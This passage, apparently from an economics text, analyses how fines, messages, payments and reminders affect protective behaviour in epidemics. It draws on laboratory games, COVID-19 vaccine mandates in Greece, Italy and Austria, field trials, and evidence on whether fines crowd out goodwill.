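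Gallo and colleagues looked for the round at which behaviour changed most abruptly. With the fine, it was round 21, the first under the new policy, in every subdivision of the data. With the video, it was also round 21 overall, but this result did not hold in smaller subdivisions. This shows that behaviour changed at the break, but a restart would also cause such a change. Leaving out the first ten rounds of each part does more to rule out a restart effect, since such effects usually fade, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether ten rounds were enough. The figures could also underestimate the effects of both policies, if protection would have kept falling without them.

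The comparison between the fine and the video is more reliable, because both sets of groups had the interruption. But the interruptions were not identical, since in China the instructions with the video took about twice as long as those with the fine.

High starting levels can't be the main reason why the fine did so little, because people in Hubei started from a higher level than people elsewhere and the fine had at least as large an effect on them. High starting levels may still have contributed. In the Chinese complete network, about 67% were already protecting, which left only 13 percentage points to the predicted 80%, and the people who respond most readily to a fine may have been protecting anyway.

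Small stakes seem a better explanation. In the complete network, where the others protected 67% of the time, a player facing the fine could expect about 55 points a round by protecting and 44 by not protecting. A self-interested player should have switched to protecting, but the difference in money was tiny. The Chinese participants were paid for four randomly chosen rounds from each part, at 50 points to the yuan, so a player who never protected paid 1.2 yuan in fines, compared with average earnings of 17.7 yuan. People might respond more strongly to a fine of several hundred dollars.

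The video is harder to interpret, because its predicted effect was zero and almost any influence on people would count against the prediction. If participants cared somewhat about each other but had not thought much about the harm of going unprotected, the video should work better when that harm is greater. The American results fit this explanation. An unprotected player does far more harm at α = 65% than at α = 15%, and the video had a detectable effect only at the higher α. A simple wish to please the experimenters should have raised protection at both. The argument would be stronger if Gallo and colleagues had tested the difference between the two effects directly, because one significant result and one insignificant one don't establish that the effects differ.

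The experiments also don't show how long a video's effect lasts. The Chinese sessions lasted about an hour and the American ones about half an hour, so participants made their last decision minutes after watching the video.

### Other messages, and what people expect of them

*The transmission game* (Woike, Hafenbrädl and colleagues, 2022) compared five interventions in a simulated outbreak with 700 people and real money. A simple message about what people ought to do (an injunctive norm) was the most effective. Two interventions that helped participants foresee the consequences of risky behaviour came next. Information about what other people were doing and running updates on current risk ranked below these.

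Self-interest does not easily explain this ranking. An injunctive norm contains no information about a player's own payoff, so it should have no effect, yet it ranked first. Information about others ranked low, which is easier to explain because it can encourage free-riding. It may also matter whether the information is about others' choices or the results of those choices. In *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild*, 494 people spent 12 weeks playing a game in which a fictional disease spread between their phones by Bluetooth when they came near each other. The researchers varied what players learned about other people's vaccination choices and the consequences, and players responded to this feedback.

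After the American experiment, Gallo and colleagues asked participants how effective they thought fines and messages were at promoting distancing. Participants significantly overestimated how effective messages were, compared with the video's actual effect in the game, whether they had just watched the video (p = 0.001) or had played with the fine instead (p < 0.0001).

The overestimate also matters for the theory, because self-interested people who overestimate a video's effect may respond by free-riding. But protection did not fall after the video in either country, so any free-riding was too weak to cancel whatever pushed protection up. Gallo and colleagues conclude that a government that asked the public which policy would work could end up choosing messages because people believed in them, even though those people's own behaviour did not support that belief.

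## Enforcing the fine and comparing it with messages outside the laboratory

In the experiments, the software fined every unprotected player in every round. Outside the laboratory, a health ministry has to find out who went unprotected and then get them to pay. Self-interested people therefore weigh the expected fine, which takes the place of f in the earlier formulas:

Expected fine = stated fine × chance of paying it

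If Ana has a 10% chance of paying, the stated fine must be 150 points to discourage her as much as a fine of 15 that she is sure to pay. A stated fine of 15 would take only 1.5 points from her on average, which is too little to change anyone's choice in either network at either value of α. The next table shows the stated fines that produce the best number of protectors in the complete network.

| Chance of paying | Correct stated fines, α = 15% | Correct stated fines, α = 65% |
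| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 13.5 to 18.2 | 12 to just under 25 |
| 50% | 27 to 36 | 24 to just under 50 |
| 10% | 135 to 182 | 120 to just under 250 |

If 100 points of health are worth $10,000, a fine of 150 points is equivalent to $15,000. Few governments would fine someone that much for standing too close to others in a queue.

The ministry also has to know the chance of paying. With α at 65%, a stated fine of 150 points is right if that chance is between 8% and just under 17%. With α at 15%, the chance must be between 9% and about 12%. If the ministry hires more inspectors but leaves the fine unchanged, and the chance rises to 20%, the expected fine becomes 30 points and all five players protect. This overshoot lowers the total to 275.

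Inspections are expensive, while raising the stated fine costs nothing. The economist Gary Becker concluded in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a government can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. For a risk-neutral player, only the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine matters. A risk-averse player would fear a rare, large fine more than a frequent, small one with the same average loss. With the formula for moderate risk aversion used earlier (a = 0.02), a 10% chance of losing 150 points is as bad as losing 53 points for certain.

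### Small penalties that come every time

People who learn from experience may react in the opposite way and ignore a rare fine. Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, studied this with a four-player game in which each player chooses a responsible or a reckless action. A reckless player gains 1 point 98% of the time and loses 60 points the other 2%, for an average loss of 0.22 points. If all four are responsible, nobody gains or loses points. If at least one is reckless, each responsible player also has a 2% chance of losing 60 points, for an average loss of 1.2 points.

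The game has two equilibria, one where everyone is responsible and one where everyone is reckless. When the other three players are responsible, the fourth is too, because being reckless loses 0.22 points on average. When anyone else is reckless, a responsible player loses 1.2 points on average and a reckless one only 0.22, so everyone is reckless. Players therefore have more reason to take precautions when others do, whereas in the five-player game they have less.

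Roth and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States and Canada to play 60 rounds in fixed conditions, with about 50 people in each condition. The instructions didn't mention disease.

| Version | What changes | Average points from being reckless | Responsible choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic game | Nothing | −0.22 | 9% |
| Alert app | Responsible players face no risk from others | −0.22 | 9% |
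| Certain penalty | Reckless players lose 1.2 points every time | −1.42 | 85% |
| Unreliable penalty | Reckless players lose 1.2 points 95% of the time and gain 24 the other 5% | −0.16 | 60% |

Self-interest alone explains the result in the third row. A reckless player now loses 1.42 points on average, more than the 1.2 points a responsible player can lose, so only the responsible equilibrium remains. Any guaranteed penalty above 0.98 points would have had this effect.

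The standard theory explains the other rows less easily. The alert app makes the responsible choice better on average whatever the others do, yet 91% of choices were reckless. The unreliable penalty makes recklessness slightly more profitable on average than in the basic game, yet responsible choices rose from 9% to 60%. Roth and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people pick whatever worked best in a few similar past rounds. An event that happens 2% of the time has less than a 10% chance of appearing in five remembered rounds. Recklessness therefore seems to gain a point without any loss, unless a small loss follows it nearly every time.

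Frequent small penalties may therefore work better than rare large ones. Suppose Ana judges the risk of a fine from the last five times she went unprotected. If she had a 10% chance of being fined each time, there is a 59% chance that she remembers no fine. If she remembers one fine of 150 points, it averages 30 points an occasion, which is enough to make her protect herself even when she shouldn't. A rare large fine would deter most people too little and others too much, even though the expected fine is the same for everyone.

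Roth and colleagues did not test a rare, large penalty, so the comparison is a prediction from their explanation, not a result. Their players also saw after each round what the other choice would have earned, which people in an epidemic seldom learn. The penalty was small compared with the 60-point loss, but it was larger than the one point a player could gain by being reckless. The idea suits masks and distancing, which people decide on every day, but most people decide about a vaccine too few times to learn from experience.

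### Fines for staying unvaccinated

Greece, Italy and Austria each made COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for a large part of the general population, with fines for people who refused.

| Country | Who had to vaccinate | Stated fine | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | People aged 60 and over | €50 for January 2022, then €100 a month | The state collected some of it and cancelled the rest in 2024 |
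| Italy | People aged 50 and over, and some professions | €100 once | The government repeatedly suspended payment and cancelled unpaid fines in 2024 |
| Austria | Everyone over 18 | Up to €3,600 | The government dropped the law before checking anyone |

Greece announced its rule on 30 November 2021. Of about 550,000 unvaccinated people in the age group, about 217,000 had received a dose or made an appointment by the January deadline, according to in.gr's *Thousands of unvaccinated people over 60 face fines* (2022). Greek City Times' *Greek government continues to fine unvaccinated citizens over 60* (2022) reported that the authorities fined 317,962 people for January. The authorities did not need inspectors. AADE's *Απάντηση στη με αρ. πρωτ. 1394/06.03.2024 αναφορά κοινοβουλευτικού ελέγχου* (2024), a letter to parliament from the Greek tax authority, describes a state database that identified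 people who had not complied and passed their names to the tax office.

Detection was therefore close to certain, but payment was not. The government suspended the fine from 15 April 2022, when someone who had stayed unvaccinated from the start owed up to €300. Protothema's *Covid-19 €100 scrapped from April 15 in Greece* (2022) reports the health minister as saying that the state would still collect this money. AADE's *Απάντηση στην 204/24.07.2023 ερώτηση κοινοβουλευτικού ελέγχου* (2023) records that by July 2023, 154,251 people had paid a total of €17.6 million, and the authorities had cut €3.6 million from the fines of 42,364 people who had paid nothing or only part. If everyone fined for January had stayed unvaccinated until April, they would have owed about €92 million after those reductions. The state had collected about a fifth of that, and a somewhat higher share of what people actually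 owed, because some of them got vaccinated in the meantime. The average payment across everyone fined for January was about €55.

Greeks who refused to pay could be denied a tax clearance certificate, which people with more than €30 in overdue tax debts could not get unless they arranged to settle. In August 2023 the Greek Ministry of National Economy and Finance rejected the idea of cancelling the fines because so many people had already paid (*Σχετικά με την υπ΄ αριθμ. πρωτ.204/24.7.2023 Ερώτηση*, 2023). Eight months later parliament cancelled the unpaid fines and the interest on them, as AADE's *Κοινοποίηση των διατάξεων του άρθρου 12, του άρθρου 49* (2024) sets out.

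Italy was slower to enforce its fine. The deadline was 1 February 2022, but the fines began only on 1 December, for almost two million people, according to The Local's *Italy’s constitutional court upholds Covid vaccine mandate as fines kick in*. The government then suspended payment from year to year, according to Wanted in Rome's *Italy scraps fines for those who refused compulsory covid vaccine*. In December 2024 it cancelled all outstanding fines and refused refunds to people who had paid, according to ANSA's *Govt scraps COVID-jab fines on anti-vaxxers* (2024).

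Austria had the largest stated fine, €3,600, but collected nothing. Its law took effect in February 2022, with the first checks due in mid-March. ANSA's *Austria to scrap mandatory Covid vaccination* (2022) reported that the government suspended the law before then, saying the danger from the virus no longer justified such a far-reaching measure. Since there was no chance of having to pay, the expected fine was zero, though Austrians couldn't have known that in advance.

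In Greece and Italy, people who paid the fine promptly ended up worst off, while those who waited until it was cancelled paid nothing. A self-interested person who remembers this will expect to be less likely to have to pay next time, so to get the same effect in a later epidemic, a government may have to set a higher fine or collect it sooner.

### How many people the mandates persuaded

People respond to the fine they expect, so a mandate can work before anyone pays. The best estimate comes from Di Gregorio, Apostolopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine mandates in raising vaccination rates among the elderly*. They followed first doses from late summer 2021 to the end of 2022 and compared each targeted age group with a younger one that the mandate did not cover, aged 50 to 59 in Greece and 25 to 49 in Italy.

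After the mandates were announced, the rate of first doses in the targeted age group was 4.4 times the rate implied by the comparison in Greece and 2.9 times in Italy. Di Gregorio and colleagues attribute about 316,000 first doses to the Italian mandate and 176,000 to the Greek one, the latter equal to about a third of the people who were unvaccinated when it was announced. Most of these doses were given before the rules took effect. At the end of 2022, 9.5% of the targeted age group in Greece and 4.9% in Italy still had no dose.

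They found no discernible rise in Austria, but this evidence is weaker because the law covered all adults, leaving no comparison group. At the end of 2022, 13.8% of Austrian adults were unvaccinated. The health minister, Johannes Rauch, had cited surveys in which 13% of residents said they would refuse vaccination despite the mandate, according to Fox News' *Austria scraps compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, measure was suspended in March* (2022).

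Kuznetsova, Diago-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, found less favourable results. In their analysis, the Greek announcement had no significant effect, and daily doses fell by about 1,900 when the mandate took effect. In Italy, doses rose only briefly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kuznetsova and colleagues counted every dose at every age, including boosters. Even if all 176,000 extra Greek doses had come in the seven weeks between the announcement and the first fine, they would have averaged only about 3,700 a day. Greece averaged about 54,000 doses a day over the period Kuznetsova and colleagues studied, so an increase that small would be easy to miss. The comparison by age gives better evidence about first doses among older people.

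The Omicron variant weakens this comparison because it spread through Europe in the same weeks and may have frightened people over 60 more than people in their fifties. Some of the rise could therefore reflect a change in how people saw their own risk. The announcement may also have persuaded some people that the danger was serious, an effect that the fine's size would not explain.

### Telling a fine apart from a pass

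Over the same months, many governments required a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter restaurants, ride trains or go to work. In the formula, this requirement acts like a fine, since an unvaccinated person loses the value of those activities. It also resembles Roth and colleagues' certain penalty, because the loss is small and occurs every time the person tries to enter a restaurant.

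*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* compares actual uptake with an estimate of what would have happened without certificates. By the end of 2021, certificates had raised the share of the population with at least one dose by 13.0 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany. The effect in Germany became significant only when the requirement was extended to workplaces. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of such studies, also finds that uptake generally rose, but notes that several authors could not establish that the passes caused the increase.

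In Italy, the 9.7 percentage points attributed to the passes amount to more than five million people, about 18 times the number of first doses attributed to the mandate for the over-50s. But uptake was far easier to raise when Italy announced the passes, because 38% of the population had no dose. The mandate came months later and applied mostly to people who had remained unvaccinated despite the passes.

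The Italian mandate was partly a pass, since workers over 50 needed proof of vaccination or recovery to enter their workplace. Those caught inside without it faced fines of €600 to €1,500, and those turned away lost their pay, according to The Local. For an employee, the €100 fine was probably the smallest part of the penalty, so the 316,000 doses are weak evidence of the effect of a €100 fine. The Greek estimate is closer to the effect of a fine alone, because people in their fifties faced the general restrictions too.

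Passes also differ from fines because a fine moves money from one person to another, while no one gains what an unvaccinated person loses by being kept out of a restaurant. If exclusion from activities worth 15 points replaced the 15-point fine in the complete network at α = 15%, two players would still protect, but the other three would lose 45 points between them. The total would be about 285 points, compared with 330 under the fine and 312 with no policy. Exclusion would have to prevent enough infections by keeping people apart to make up the difference.

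### Payments and messages in field trials

No government assigned fines at random, but researchers have randomly assigned payments, which in theory create the same incentive as a fine of equal size. Campos-Mercade, Meier, Schneider and colleagues (2021, *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*) ran a trial with 8,286 people in Sweden and checked the results against national vaccination records. They offered one randomly chosen group 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible. The offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points from 71.6% (p = 0.005), so roughly one in seven of those who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated got a dose because of the payment.

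Most of the money went to people who would have been vaccinated anyway. Of every 100 people, about 76 collected the payment, but only about four were vaccinated because of it. The programme therefore paid out 18 payments, or about $430, for each additional vaccination.

Other groups in the trial received nudges instead. People in these groups listed four others who would benefit from their vaccination, gave arguments that might convince someone else, or took a quiz that taught them about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The nudges raised people's stated intention to get vaccinated but had only small and statistically insignificant effects on recorded vaccinations. Listing four people is the nudge in these trials most similar to the video on harm to others, and its result fits the no-effect prediction. Studies that only ask people what they plan to do could therefore overstate the effect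 of such nudges on behaviour.

A much larger trial, reported in *Messages on COVID-19 Prevention in India* (Banerjee, Alsan, Breza and colleagues, 2020), found that messages can work. In May 2020, the researchers texted 25 million people in West Bengal a link to a video of about two and a half minutes. In it, the economist Abhijit Banerjee, a Nobel laureate who grew up in the state, asked viewers to report symptoms and to keep their distance or wash their hands. The researchers randomly chose which version each postal area received. A control group of three million people received a text that pointed them to government information.

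Reports of symptoms to community health workers doubled. The share of people who had travelled outside their village in the previous two days was 20% lower than the control group's 37%, and handwashing on returning home rose by 7%. People in the same areas who had not received the video changed their behaviour by similar amounts. People reported their travel and handwashing by telephone, and some may have given the answer they thought the caller wanted.

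This success is consistent with the prediction about self-interested people. The headline results combine versions of the video that stressed the danger to the viewer with versions that stressed the danger to everyone. Early in a new epidemic, a trusted speaker can change what people believe about their own risk. A viewer might also report a fever to get help. To test the prediction, researchers would need viewers who already know their own risk and learn only about harm to others.

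*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections* (Breza, Stanford, Alsan and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar appeal in the United States, using Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home over Thanksgiving and Christmas. Recorded infections after the holidays were 3.5% lower in the randomly chosen postal areas where more people saw the advertisements. That result doesn't depend on self-reports, but here too people may have acted to protect themselves.

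Reminders have the most consistent record. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect of texting patients of a Californian health system the day after telling them they were eligible. Among 93,354 people, the reminder raised vaccination within that system by 3.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 26%. A second reminder a week later added about 1 point. Some patients also received a video designed to overcome doubts about the vaccine, but the researchers found no evidence that it increased the reminder's effect.

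In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested 22 different texts on Walmart customers. The texts raised flu vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average. In their later trial with millions of customers of the CVS pharmacy chain, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (2024), reminders raised COVID-19 booster uptake within 30 days by about 1 percentage point, or a fifth, compared with no reminder. Offering a free ride to the pharmacy as well made no further difference.

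In Sweden, people older than about 49 and a half received a letter with a vaccination appointment, while younger people had to book their own. *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics* compares people just above and just below that age and finds that the letter raised the odds of vaccination within 90 days by 30% (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%).

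| Message | What it could change for a self-interested person | Result | Does it test the no-effect prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing four people who would benefit (Sweden) | Nothing | No significant rise | Yes, approximately |
| Quiz on the vaccine (Sweden) | Beliefs about their own benefit | No significant rise | No |
| Video by a Nobel laureate (West Bengal) | Beliefs about their own risk | Less travel, more symptom reports | No |
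| Text reminders (United States) | Memory and the effort of booking | Rises of 1 to 3.6 points | No |
| Appointment letters (Sweden) | Memory and the effort of booking | Odds 30% higher | No |

A small trial can make messages about what most people do look more effective than they would be as a permanent policy, according to *The Central Role of Social Dynamics in Nudging Social Norms* (Martínez Villarreal, Rojas Méndez and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's illustration, someone who thinks 70% of people wear masks has a 59% chance of wearing one, and hearing that the figure is 80% raises this to 70%. A trial would record a gain of 11 percentage points. But if a government told everyone that 80% wore masks, only 70% would do so. If it then announced the true figure of 70%, only 59% would wear one, and the decline would continue with each accurate announcement until belief and behaviour matched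 at 40%.

To test whether this could happen in practice, they asked 2,679 people in the Colombian city of Barranquilla to predict whether a woman who arrives at a party unmasked would put on a mask. They randomly varied how many of her ten friends were wearing masks. They concluded from the answers that regularly publishing mask-wearing rates could have backfired by causing initially high rates to settle at a substantially lower level. Because the answers are predictions about a hypothetical guest, they are better evidence that publishing rates could backfire than of how large the drop would be.

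### Whether a fine displaces goodwill

All the calculations so far assume that a fine adds to people's other motives. The best-known evidence against this comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them think of lateness as something they had paid for.

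The payoff formula can include this. A player who gives others' points a weight of λ protects when 100p − 45 + λE + f is at least zero, where E is the external benefit. If the fine itself lowers λ by an amount d, it changes the player's gain from protecting by:

f − d × E

The fine backfires on that player when d × E is larger than f.

Suppose Ana has a λ of 0.35 in the complete network at α = 15%, and nobody else protects. If she protects, she loses 7.5 points and the others gain 24.1, which she values at 8.4, so she protects. The ministry then introduces a 15-point fine but catches only one player in ten, and Ana's λ drops to 0.2 because she now sees protection as a question of money. Her concern for others is now worth 4.8 points and the expected fine 1.5, which add up to 6.3. She stops protecting, and the group's total falls from 329 points to 312. If the ministry collected the fine every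 time, her concern for others and the fine would add up to 19.8 points, and she would keep protecting.

Displacement therefore does the most harm when enforcement is weak, since a fine may reduce people's goodwill just by existing but gives them an incentive only in proportion to what they expect to pay. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Students who received a tiny payment for each correct answer on a test did worse than unpaid students, while those who received more did better.

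Most of the evidence for displacement in epidemics comes from what people say they would do. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Katrin Schmelz (2021) asked 4,799 Germans near the end of the first lockdown how much they would support various measures if these were voluntary and if the state enforced them. Many were less supportive under enforcement. This drop in support was common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app but rare for masks, and it was less common among people who trusted the government. A fine for going without a mask may therefore be less likely to displace voluntary support than a fine for refusing a vaccine.

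According to The Local's *Austria announces it will scrap mandatory Covid-19 vaccination law* (2022), Rauch said that Austria's mandate had even led some people who intended to get vaccinated to decide against it, but he was defending the decision to abolish it. Kuznetsova and colleagues found that daily doses in Austria fell by about 3,000 after the government announced the mandate. But on the same day, the government replaced a lockdown for the unvaccinated with one for everybody, which removed a reason to get vaccinated quickly. They attributed the fall to this change and to confusion over changing rules. A survey in southern Italy, *Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccination in the Elderly*, found less trust in the vaccine after the pass became compulsory, but the respondents before and after were different people.

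People's behaviour gives less cause for concern. The Greek mandate greatly increased first doses among the people it targeted, so any loss of goodwill there reduced vaccination by less than the mandate raised it. Protection did not fall under the fine in the five-player experiments either. Neither result rules out later damage, and Di Gregorio and colleagues themselves warn that mandates may harm trust.

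Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) looked for such delayed harm in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, a follow-up to the Swedish trial. People who had been eligible for the 200 kronor were no less likely to take later doses without payment. The offer did not weaken their morals, their trust or their belief in the vaccine's safety, and the study was large enough to rule out even small negative effects. Telling Americans about their states' payment schemes did no harm either. This is strong evidence that paying people need not destroy their willingness to cooperate, but people may resent a €100 fine even if they would not resent a €100 payment, and nobody has run the same trial with a fine.
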